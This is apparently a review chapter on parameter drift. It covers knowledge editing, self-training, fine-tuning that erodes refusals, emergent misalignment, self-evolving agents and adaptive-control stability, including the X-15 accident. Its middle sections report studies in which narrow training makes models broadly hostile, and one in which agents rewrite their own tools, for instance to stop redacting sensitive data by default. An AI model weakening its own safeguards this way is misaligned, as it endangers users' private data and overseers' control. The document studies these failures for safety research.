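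If the old parameters fail with the present memory, the good region has moved away from them, and if the present parameters fail with the old memory, the parameters have drifted out of the old region. Both can happen at once. Restoring the old setting of 0.30 then reverses the parameter drift but doesn't fix the system, because 0.30 no longer works at 100,000 entries.

The good range also shrinks as the memory grows, and disappears at about 300,000 entries. Beyond that size, tuning doesn't help and the agent needs a different design. For example, it could return only the five highest-scoring entries, because irrelevant entries rarely score as high as relevant ones, even in a memory of a million entries.

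When a system stores knowledge in its weights, a new fact changes what the weights have to do, and the system can only record that fact by changing them.

### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a language model to replace one fact, without retraining the rest. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats certain weight matrices in the middle of the network as a lookup table. The model turns the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, into a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying k by the matrix W gives another list v, the value, which carries the associated fact. To make the key k₁ retrieve a new value v₁, the editor adds a correction to W. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give it in simplified form:

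W_new = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

The new fact is then exactly right, but other facts may change. Suppose W = (1, 0), an old fact has the key (1, 0) and the value 1, and a new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8) and should have the value 2. The matrix currently gives 0.6 for the new key, so the editor adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12). The new key now gives 2, but the old one gives 1.84 instead of 1. Because the two keys overlap, correcting the value for one also changes the value for the other.

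MEMIT, the successor to ROME, writes many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. In this simplified form, neither method contains a term that protects old facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested the effect of accumulating edits in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. At first the models forgot earlier edits gradually, then at some point they forgot nearly everything. With ROME, this happened after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts. With MEMIT, it happened before 1,500 edits in GPT-J and at around 4,000 in GPT2-XL.

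AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each edit to directions that do not affect old facts. In the example, the old key is (1, 0), so its value does not depend on the second weight, and the editor changes only that weight. Adding (0, 1.75) to the weights gives the new key its value of 2 and leaves the old value at exactly 1. This correction is longer than the unrestricted one, 1.75 against 1.4, but its direction keeps it from changing the old value.

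In a real model, the protected directions come from a sample of old knowledge, and the protection is only approximate. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the sampled keys usually have some component in every direction, so no direction is completely free, but AlphaEdit treats the least used ones as if they were. If another old fact in the example has the key (1, 0.05), the edit shifts its value by 0.0875. Ten such edits in the same direction would shift it by almost 0.9. On Llama3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that this leakage grew steadily over 2,000 edits and was often worse than with MEMIT, which doesn't restrict the direction of edits.

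They also tracked the total distance the weights had moved. When an editor did not account for earlier edits, overlapping corrections accumulated, the total distance grew very rapidly, and the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU collapsed. An editor that accounted for past edits moved the weights less and preserved the model for longer. Liu and colleagues prove that accounting for past edits reduces the total distance, provided no two edits pull in opposing directions. Making each edit smaller also reduced the distance, but the model then learned the new facts less well.

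Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit experiments and mostly confirmed them. After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B preferred the new answer in 99% of cases. However, its score on closely related facts, which should have stayed the same, fell from 89% to 69%. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the old knowledge that was sampled, and the keys of related facts probably lie close to those of the edited ones. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance stayed stable up to about 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened general abilities and the model's handling of unsafe requests, which none of the edits concerned.

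Such a method can add only a limited number of facts exactly, because a matrix with d input dimensions can assign arbitrary values to at most d independent keys. In Llama3-8B, d is 14,336 for the edited matrices, and old knowledge already uses many of those dimensions, so a failure after several thousand edits is unsurprising. But this limit can't explain every collapse, since MEMIT failed sooner in GPT-J than in GPT2-XL, whose matrices are smaller.

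BetaEdit adds a penalty for leakage and recalculates the protected directions as edits accumulate. Liu and colleagues report that it still works after 10,000 edits, when most earlier editors score close to zero. Postponing the collapse is useful, but a system that learns a hundred facts a day would reach 10,000 in just over three months. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists other recent methods, including EvoEdit, which also updates the protected directions, and LOKI, which aims at lifelong editing without storing past edits.

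### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces SEAL, a system that lets a model choose how it is trained on new information. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from it. SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text, and the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL then trains the model to write self-edits like the ones that led to better answers.

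Training Qwen2.5-7B on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, barely more than no training. Training on SEAL's self-edits raised this to 47.0%, slightly more than training on text that the much larger GPT-4.1 had written. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, including the learning rate and how to vary the training examples. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked to be solvable.

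Zweiger and colleagues also applied self-edits for one passage after another to the same model. Accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually as new ones were added, though the model did not collapse. This is expected, because the reward measured only how well the model answered questions about the current passage, so SEAL had no check on whether an edit kept the model in the region that was good for earlier passages. LoRA, the fine-tuning method SEAL uses, restricts each change to a few directions per matrix, but nothing ensures that those directions are harmless to earlier knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for forgetting to the reward, or restricting edits as AlphaEdit does.

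### Safety loss after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the new data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which includes the experiment with ten harmful examples mentioned earlier, also reports results from training models on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed over 30% of harmful requests, up from about 5%, and a Llama-2 chat model obeyed about 16%, up from under 1%.

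The safety requirement had not changed, so the parameters left a fixed region, and a small move was enough. In the basin measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights only a tiny fraction of the distance that random noise could move them without harm. Fine-tuning on the harmful dataset did more damage but moved them even less.

A later paper by Qi and others, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), offers a partial explanation. Safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, and a model that begins by refusing or complying usually continues that way. Training on ordinary instructions rewards helpful openings, which compete with refusals. A small change in the probabilities of the first few words can therefore switch the whole answer between refusal and compliance.

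### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The damage therefore depended partly on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

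Later experiments traced the effect to very few directions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-one LoRA change, the lowest rank possible, to a single layer. In a companion paper, they found a direction in a model's internal signals that carried much of the misbehaviour. Removing this direction also reduced misbehaviour in models trained on different harmful data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI (2025) found internal features resembling a "toxic persona" that become more active after narrow training on bad answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

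This suggests that the original model already represents a generally malicious character, and that narrow training makes it more prominent. But it does not explain why a model learns to misbehave generally when misbehaving in one area would have been enough. Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated this by training a model on bad medical advice while penalising any change in its other answers. The model could learn to limit its misbehaviour to medicine, but this required a larger change to the weights for the same training loss. The narrow solution also deteriorated faster when they perturbed it. General misbehaviour was thus closer to the starting point and more robust, which shows that a wide region can contain bad behaviour.

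### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. When both methods reached the same score on a new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had usually kept more of its old abilities.

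Their explanation concerns how far the outputs move. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in a short form 30% of the time and correctly in a long form 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct forms. If it keeps their ratio, the model ends at 75% short and 25% long, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is

ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92

If a teacher's dataset contains only long answers, a model that imitates it will give only long answers, and its divergence from the original model will be ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. This model is always right, as is the one that keeps the original ratio between right answers, but the imitating model has changed much more. By this measure, no distribution that is always right can be closer to the original than the one that keeps the ratio.

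In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in language models. The distance the weights moved was a poorer predictor. In the image task, supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage of reinforcement learning does not come from the method as such. They also checked whether reinforcement learning changes only a few weights, and attributed the apparent sparsity to rounding in bfloat16.

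Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces sometimes. If a new law was not in its training data, the model will hardly ever state the law's contents by chance, so someone has to supply the text. Reinforcement learning is therefore better suited to improving existing abilities than to adding facts. It also keeps the model close to the original only as far as the reward allows, so rewarding flattery would lead to the flattering model nearest to the original.

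### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image network on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy was as high as 89% on early tasks but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. This is different from forgetting, because they tested the network on the task it had just practised.

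A freshly initialised network could learn the new task, so good parameters for it still existed. But gradient descent could not reach them from where the old network's weights had moved. Dohare and colleagues found several signs of this: many of the old network's units had stopped responding to any input, its weights had grown larger, and its internal signals had become less varied.

The two-weight model shows how a unit can stop responding. Suppose the model's inner signal passes through a rectified linear unit, so that the output for the input 1 is w₂ × max(0, w₁). The weights are at (1, 1) when the right output changes from 1 to −1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the next step moves them to (−0.2, −0.2). The inner signal is now negative, so the unit outputs 0 and both slopes are zero. If the right output later returns to 1, the weights stay where they are, even though (1, 1) would again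 give the right output.

Tests of present behaviour can easily miss loss of plasticity. A network may answer every old question correctly and still be unable to follow the good region when it next moves. A system that depends on re-tuning therefore needs periodic tests of how fast it can learn something new. Most of Dohare and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks and thousands of task changes, so it is uncertain how soon large language models would show the same problem. Their remedy, which resets a few little-used units at a time, is one of the methods for keeping a system adaptable.

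### The case against isolated self-training

Some systems learn from data that they generate themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from people and stay safe, all at once. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Let π* be the distribution of outputs that human standards of safety call for, and Pₜ the distribution that the system trains on in round t. The KL divergence of π* from Pₜ measures how unsafe the system is.
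2. If the system is isolated, all it knows about π* comes from its starting state. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, later states cannot contain more information about π* than earlier ones.
3. In each round the system trains on N samples of its own output. A kind of output with probability p is missing from all of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np).
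4. If neither a rare safe output nor anything similar appears in the samples, training does nothing to maintain it, and its probability tends to fall.
5. As rare safe outputs disappear, the system moves away from π*.

The data processing inequality rules out an increase in information, but information can stay the same, as when someone copies a file without errors. So the second step does not show that safety has to decline, and the argument depends entirely on the fourth.

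In the fourth step, Wang and colleagues assume that when the samples miss an output's whole neighbourhood, the output's expected probability falls by some fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. But the samples will not always miss it. Suppose a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data, N is 1,000 and a safe output has a probability of 0.001. The samples miss the output 37% of the time, and the model then never produces it again. In the other 63% of cases it appears at least once, often more than once, and its average probability over all cases is still 0.001. The process eventually eliminates rare outputs, whether they are safe or unsafe. For the system to become more dangerous and not just more uniform, something else has to favour the unsafe outputs.

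Neural networks also generalise. A model trained to refuse one harmful request may keep refusing others that never appear in its training data. Wang and colleagues allow for this by referring to neighbourhoods, but their theory does not specify how large these are, and its conclusions depend on their size.

The theory's measure of safety is also debatable. A system that came to give the same harmless answer every time would count as less safe, because it would have moved far from π*. The theory also covers only systems that train on fresh samples of their own output. An isolated system could instead keep a fixed set of harmful requests and correct refusals from its first day and train on them in every round. The refusals would then stay in its training data without anything entering from outside.

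A more persuasive version of the argument is that agents talking among themselves about mathematics or code seldom receive harmful requests, so their data contain few refusals. Qi and colleagues show that training on ordinary data without refusals can weaken safety even when people choose the data. The danger then comes from training that leaves out safety, and isolation makes it worse because no one is there to notice.

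Wang and colleagues support their theory with cases from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, agents adopted an invented lobster religion called "Crustafarianism" and wrote scriptures for it. In another, an agent replied several times to a call to overthrow humanity, each time with the same irrelevant compliment about software. These cases are poor evidence. People set up the agents and can instruct them, so Moltbook is not isolated, and talking there does not retrain a model's weights. The agents that wrote scriptures may simply have been playing along. The researchers also picked the cases without counting how often agents behaved well.

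The experiments with Qwen3-8B are more relevant. One system trained its weights by having one agent set questions for another, while a second only stored experience in memory. After 20 rounds, both were easier to manipulate with prompts designed to do so, and both gave fewer truthful answers. The harmfulness of the first system's answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The memory-based system resisted attacks for longer but lost truthfulness faster.

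These results show a decline, but they don't show that isolation caused it. Wang and colleagues describe no comparison system that went through the same training with human correction or outside data. With only 50 harmful requests, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small changes between rounds are weak evidence of a real change. The starting score of 3.6 means the attacks already worked well before any self-training. A better test would run the same loop with and without outside data, and with and without stored refusals.

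### Changing memory, fixed weights

Many agents keep their weights fixed and change only their memory, instructions or tools. If we count all three as part of the knowledge store, any lasting change in such an agent's behaviour is a case of the good region moving away from the fixed weights.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents in a simulated household that stored experience only from harmless tasks. Attacks on the agents succeeded more often soon after they began storing experience. The success rate stayed high, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. Harmless content in the knowledge store therefore doesn't guarantee that old weights will handle it safely.

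In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The assistants first worked on ordinary tasks and could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then froze these changes and tested the assistants on new tasks. One assistant, for example, had rewritten a tool so that it removed sensitive details only on request instead of by default.

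The changed assistants completed 47.2% of the new tasks, against 35.7% for unchanged ones. They also violated safety rules in 43.9% of the tests, while the unchanged ones never did. This contrast is partly due to the method, because the researchers searched for tests that an unchanged assistant would pass and a changed one would fail. Das and colleagues also report results for all the candidate tests they generated, which give a fairer comparison. Changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unchanged ones failed 833 (24%), so self-modification raised the failure rate by eight percentage points instead of 44. Even these figures do not measure how often failures occur in everyday use, since the search shaped the candidates too.

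Changed tools caused failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for changed instructions and 37% for changed memory procedures. A faulty tool repeats its fault whenever the agent uses it, even if the agent's reasoning is sound. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) likewise notes that one bad update can affect many later decisions, and that failures to retain good behaviour were concentrated in a few runs. An average over all runs could therefore hide severe failures in a few agents.

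### What remains unmeasured

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and concluded that nobody has established how common drift is when there is no attacker. Much of the research tests whether harmful content planted in an agent's memory takes effect. This shows that an attack is possible, but not how often an agent goes wrong without one.

Even studies of ordinary conversations can be hard to interpret. In one study that the survey discusses, twelve models later failed 71.9% of the time when they had saved a user's claim to memory and 45.0% of the time when they had not. But the models selected which claims to save, so the saved claims may have been more misleading to begin with.

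The survey proposes to follow agents over a stream of harmless tasks, repeat the same safety tests throughout, and record which updates the agent accepted and rejected. Without the rejected updates, researchers cannot tell whether an agent became less safe because its experience offered no better updates or because it kept choosing updates that raised its score but made it less safe. Chen, Feng and colleagues also want tests to continue after a repair. An agent may pass immediately after someone deletes a bad memory, then fail again because a summary or tool based on that memory survived. The survey treats the impossibility argument of Wang and colleagues as a constraint for designers to consider, not as an established law.

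*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives simulated values for some of the missing numbers. It models 847 workflows, using the assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models, in which groups of agents with fixed weights get worse at their work over hundreds of interactions. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate is 87.3% in stable groups but 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures follow from whatever the simulation assumes about drift. The limitations section is misleading on this point because it refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months and to systems that the study "evaluated".

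The figures are therefore not evidence of how fast real agents drift. The paper is more useful for its list of things to monitor, such as which tools an agent picks, how consistently it answers equivalent questions and how often people have to correct it. It also suggests plausible mechanisms for drift. An agent's context, the text it can see while it works, may fill up with outdated material. The agent may also use its earlier answers as examples for later ones, so one long-winded answer could lead to more.

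Drift of this kind can occur without any update to the memory or tools. Chen, Feng and colleagues advise researchers to separate it from drift through lasting updates. One way is to start a fresh session with the same weights, memory and tools. If the agent's behaviour recovers, the accumulated context caused the drift. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something the agent has stored.

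## How fast parameters may change: evidence from adaptive control

Adaptive control is the engineering of controllers that adjust their own parameters while they run. An aircraft, for example, gets lighter as it burns fuel and meets thinner air as it climbs, so the settings that steer it well change during the flight. Since about 1970, engineers have developed a detailed theory of when such controllers stay stable, meaning that the system they control settles down again after a disturbance. The systems in this theory are far smaller than neural networks, but the theory covers how fast a system may move through a region in which every point is good, which maps of good regions leave out.

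### Stable settings and unstable switching

Suppose the state of a system is a pair of numbers x = (x₁, x₂) that changes at the rate x′ = Ax, where the matrix A holds the parameters. Take two settings, written row by row:

A₁ = [[−1, 10], [−100, −1]]

A₂ = [[−1, 100], [−10, −1]]

With A fixed at either setting, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 31.6i and the state spirals in towards zero. Because their real part is −1, the spiral shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per time unit. Every matrix on the straight line between A₁ and A₂ also has eigenvalues with real part −1, so the two settings lie in one connected stable region.

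The two spirals have different shapes, however. Under A₁ the state moves on a long, narrow ellipse that stretches along x₂, and under A₂ the ellipse stretches along x₁. A quarter turn takes about 0.05 time units. If the system switches after every quarter turn, the state travels only along the outward part of each ellipse:

| Time | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting just used | – | A₁ | A₂ | A₁ | A₂ |
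| State | (1, 0) | (0, −3.0) | (−9.1, 0) | (0, 27) | (82, 0) |

The state grows about ninefold every 0.1 time units, or more than a billionfold in one time unit. Tests that hold the parameters fixed would pass both settings and every setting between them.

### The slow-variation theorem

Slow change removes the problem. Let A(t) vary with time, and suppose that

- the entries of A(t) stay below some fixed limit;
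- at every moment, all eigenvalues of A(t) have a real part of at most −α, for some fixed α > 0;
- A(t) changes at a rate ‖A′(t)‖ that never exceeds a small enough number ε.

Every solution of x′ = A(t)x then shrinks to zero exponentially. The size of ε depends on the limits in the first two conditions.

The proof gives each frozen matrix its own measure of energy, xᵀPx, where P solves AᵀP + PA = −I. While A is fixed, this energy falls at the rate |x|². When A moves, P moves too, which can add energy at a rate of up to 2p²‖A′‖|x|², where p is the largest size that P reaches. The energy therefore keeps falling if

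‖A′(t)‖ < 1/(2p²)

In the example, p is about 2.75 and the distance from A₁ to A₂ is 90, so a steady move from one to the other is guaranteed to be safe if it takes at least 1,360 time units, which is a very cautious bound. Sudden switches are also safe if the system stays at each setting for at least 1.2 time units. The ellipses can stretch the state by at most a factor of 3.2, and the spiral offsets that in 1.2 time units, so the state shrinks in the long run.

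Some systems stay stable however fast their parameters change. If ẋ = Ax with A = [[−1, k], [−k, −1]], then |x|² falls at the same rate for every k, so k can change arbitrarily fast, even in jumps. A system can become unstable under fast changes when each setting is stable but no single measure of energy falls under all of them.

A similar result holds for some adaptive controllers. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky combined settings prepared in advance for different flight conditions with automatically tuned parameters. They showed that the aircraft's state stays bounded if the commands it follows vary slowly enough. Ashby's rule that a higher level should change more slowly than a lower one has the same basis.

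### Parameter drift behind a quiet output

A tuner that changes parameters slowly can still move them out of the stable region. In adaptive control, "parameter drift" originally meant this failure, in which the parameters wander while the output looks normal.

Suppose a system has the output y, which should be zero, and changes at the rate y′ = y + u + d. Here u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance. Without control, any error grows. The controller applies u = −ky, which makes the system stable if k is above 1. Since the designer does not know how large k must be, the controller raises it for as long as there is an error:

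k′ = γy²

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Without a disturbance this works. The error dies out, and k stops at some sufficient value.

Now let d be a constant 0.5. Suppose also that the motor that carries out the controller's commands has two short lags, each with a time constant of 0.1, which the designer left out. Engineers call such details unmodelled dynamics. With them, the system is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. It then fails as follows:

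1. The disturbance keeps y away from zero. For a given k, y settles at 0.5/(k − 1).
2. The update rule treats this as an error that a larger k would remove, and raises k.
3. A larger k does make y smaller, so performance appears to improve. The drift slows down but never stops.
4. When k passes 16.2, the lags turn each correction into a push in the wrong direction, and y begins to oscillate with growing swings.

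With γ = 1 and k starting at 3:

| Time | 0 | 156 | 1,323 | 4,672 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 3 | 6 | 11 | 16.2 |
| Output y | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The output is best just before the system fails. Halving the disturbance makes the system take about four times as long to fail, but doesn't prevent the failure.

In this example k can only rise, so the oscillation never ends. In many other adaptive systems the parameters can move both ways, and the oscillation supplies the varied data that were missing. The parameters return to sensible values, the output settles, and the drift starts again. Engineers call this cycle "bursting".

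### Persistent excitation

Data determine the parameters only if the signals vary enough. If a controller estimates θ₁ and θ₂ from the sum θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂, and w₁ always equals w₂, the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ is free to drift, as in the earlier model with two matching inputs. The signals w = (w₁, w₂) are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

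∫ w(s)w(s)ᵀ ds ≥ αI, taken from t to t + T

The condition requires the integral over every window of length T to be at least some α > 0 in every direction. For w = (1, 1) the integral is zero in the direction (1, −1), so the condition fails. For w = (1, sin t) and T = 2π it holds with α = π.

With persistent excitation, a standard estimator's parameter errors shrink exponentially if there is no disturbance and stay bounded if disturbances are small. Without persistent excitation, the estimator does not correct parameter drift in directions that the data leave undetermined.

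### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, several groups had proved that adaptive controllers are stable, but their proofs assumed that the designer knew the structure of the controlled system. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. The designer believes the system is first-order, with the transfer function 2/(s + 1), which describes how it responds to inputs of different frequencies. The real system has an additional fast, well-damped part:

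2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller computes u = k_y y + k_r r from the output y and the command r, and adjusts the gains k_y and k_r. When both gains are fixed, the loop is stable for every k_y between about −17 and 0.5. This range is wide and connected, and the simulations started well inside it, at k_y = −0.65.

Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant command of 2 and added a small sine wave, 0.5 sin 8t, to the measured output. The output appeared to settle, but the parameter k_y kept drifting, and the loop became unstable within 560 seconds. The parameter drifted because the update rule integrates the product of the error and the measured signals. If the error contains a sin(ωt + φ) and a measured signal contains c sin ωt, their product has the average ½ac cos φ. The integral of a nonzero constant grows without limit, so the parameter does too. With a = c = 0.1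 and φ = 0, it moves by 5 every 1,000 seconds.

When commands were constant, Rohrs and colleagues found this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried, and also with a constant disturbance. The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so filtering only delayed the failure.

A different failure took less than 20 seconds to develop. Rohrs and colleagues removed the disturbance and made the command oscillate at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the real system's output lags its input by half a cycle. The system's oscillations grew violently while both parameters were still well inside the range that is stable when they are held fixed. A slightly larger oscillation in the command at 8 radians per second did not cause instability. As in the switching example, parameters that change in step with the state can make the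 system unstable without leaving the stable region.

In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. In the 1985 version, Rohrs and colleagues limited this conclusion to systems with unmodelled dynamics, which changes little because every physical system has them. They also acknowledged that sufficient excitation may overcome some of the problems. This is a larger concession, but they added that even a well-excited controller may tolerate only extremely small disturbances.

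Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the criticised designs, replied in a commentary printed with the paper. He argued that a constant command can determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two. In the simulated system, every pair of parameters with k_r = 0.5 − k_y makes the output match a constant command, so the parameters can slide along this line from k_y = −0.65 to −17 without changing the settled output. A sine-wave command of low enough frequency and large enough size determines both parameters and stops the drift. If the designer cannot choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring how varied the signals are and, when they are too uniform, adding small test signals or switching off adaptation.

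The two sides disagreed less about the mathematics than about which conditions a designer can count on. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that strong low-frequency test signals can swamp a disturbance, but such signals also disturb the system the controller is meant to keep steady. The debate led to a joint paper the same year, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

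### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the US Air Force pilot Michael Adams died when his X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke apart in a dive. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

Only one of the three X-15 aircraft had the MH-96 adaptive controller. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised its gains, which set how strongly it reacted to errors, until it detected oscillations at frequencies typical of instability, and then lowered them. This kept the gains as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, and noticed the difference most during re-entry.

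Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the start of the accident to a wingtip-pod experiment that nobody had tested under flight conditions. One minute after launch, the experiment's motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the automatic damping of pitch and roll disengaged. Adams had also switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and probably misread it when he took direct control of the small thrusters that turn the aircraft in thin air. The aircraft yawed further and further off course while ground control kept telling him that he looked good. It then entered a spin.

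Adams came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gains were near their maximum. A speed limit makes such oscillations worse because the surface lags behind commands that change faster than it can move. At 26 degrees per second, a surface can follow a swing of ±10 degrees only up to about 0.4 cycles per second.

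Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented them by disengaging the MH-96, as the procedure required. They also conclude that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first signs of trouble. The adaptive controller therefore explains the break-up but not the loss of control that preceded it. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes interacting failures in the power supply, flight control and instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions.

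Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role in the accident. They simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault, and they infer that this controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. That claim is too broad for their evidence. They had no recorded data from the flight and guessed the form of the fault, and with the MH-96 their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, although the real one did. Their simulation also leaves out the misread display and the reassurances from the ground.

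The MH-96 was designed to operate at the edge of stability because performance was best there, much as the best learning rates for neural networks often lie close to divergence. The accident happened because conditions changed quickly while the controller had little stability margin, not through the slow drift that Rohrs described.

### Four changes to the update rule

Most adaptive controllers use some version of the rule

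θ′ = γew

where θ is the list of parameters, e is the error and w is the list of signals that the parameters multiply. In the example above, θ is k, and e and w are both y. Engineers have four standard ways of stopping the drift.

**Dead zone.** The controller ignores errors that the disturbance alone could cause:

θ′ = γew if |e| > e₀, and θ′ = 0 otherwise

With e₀ = 0.1, k stops at 6 in the example. If the designer sets e₀ from a known upper limit on the disturbance, the drift is bounded and the error ends up at about e₀ or less. However, the controller doesn't try to reduce errors smaller than e₀, even those it could remove. The protection also fails if the disturbance is larger than expected. With d = 2 instead of 0.5, k would have to reach 21 before the error fell to 0.1, but the system becomes unstable at k = 16.2.

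**Leakage**, or σ-modification, constantly pulls the parameters towards a chosen value θ₀:

θ′ = γ[ew − σ(θ − θ₀)]

Leakage pulls k toward a chosen value θ₀, and the designer doesn't need to know a bound on the disturbance in advance. With σ = 0.002 and θ₀ = 0, k settles at about 5.7. If the disturbance disappears, the pull continues, and k falls from 3 to below 1 in about 550 time units. The system is then unstable, and the error grows until it drives k up again, so leakage can itself cause bursts. Choosing θ₀ = 5 would avoid this, but the designer would have to know a good value beforehand. Penalties that anchor a neural network's weights to earlier values have the same form.

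The designer must also choose the leakage rate. *Parameter Learning for Performance Adaptation* (Peek and Antsaklis, 1990) studies an adaptive controller for a flexible space antenna. The controller's designers had chosen the leakage rates and other settings mainly to ensure stability. Outside a narrow range of conditions, the antenna remained stable but overshot and oscillated too much to be useful.

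**e-modification** makes the pull proportional to the error:

θ′ = γ[ew − ν|e|(θ − θ₀)]

The pull now vanishes when the error does, so a controller without disturbances can keep the parameters it has learned. In the example, with ν = 0.02 and θ₀ = 0, k settles at about 5.5 with the disturbance and stays near 3 without it. The parameters remain bounded, but the bound may lie outside the stable range. With ν = 0.002, k approaches 16.3, just outside that range.

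**Projection** keeps the parameters inside a set that the designer knows to be safe. Inside the set, the ordinary rule applies. At the boundary, the controller removes any part of the update that points outwards:

θ′ = γe[w − (wᵀn)n]

where n is the outward direction, of length 1. If the designer limits k to the range from 2 to 10, it drifts up to 10 and stays there, and the system remains stable. Projection gives the most direct guarantee of the four, since the parameters cannot leave the set, but it requires the most knowledge. The set must contain good values both now and later, and it is usually convex. Projection also doesn't limit speed, so a system such as the one with A₁ and A₂ could still become unstable inside the set.

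The early proofs for these methods assumed a correct model, or covered only systems that started close enough to their target. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics without restricting where the system starts. Their proof covers linear systems that do not change with time and whose full state can be measured. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) proved that an aircraft's state stays bounded despite limits on how far and how fast its control surfaces can move. These limits mattered in the X-15's last seconds.

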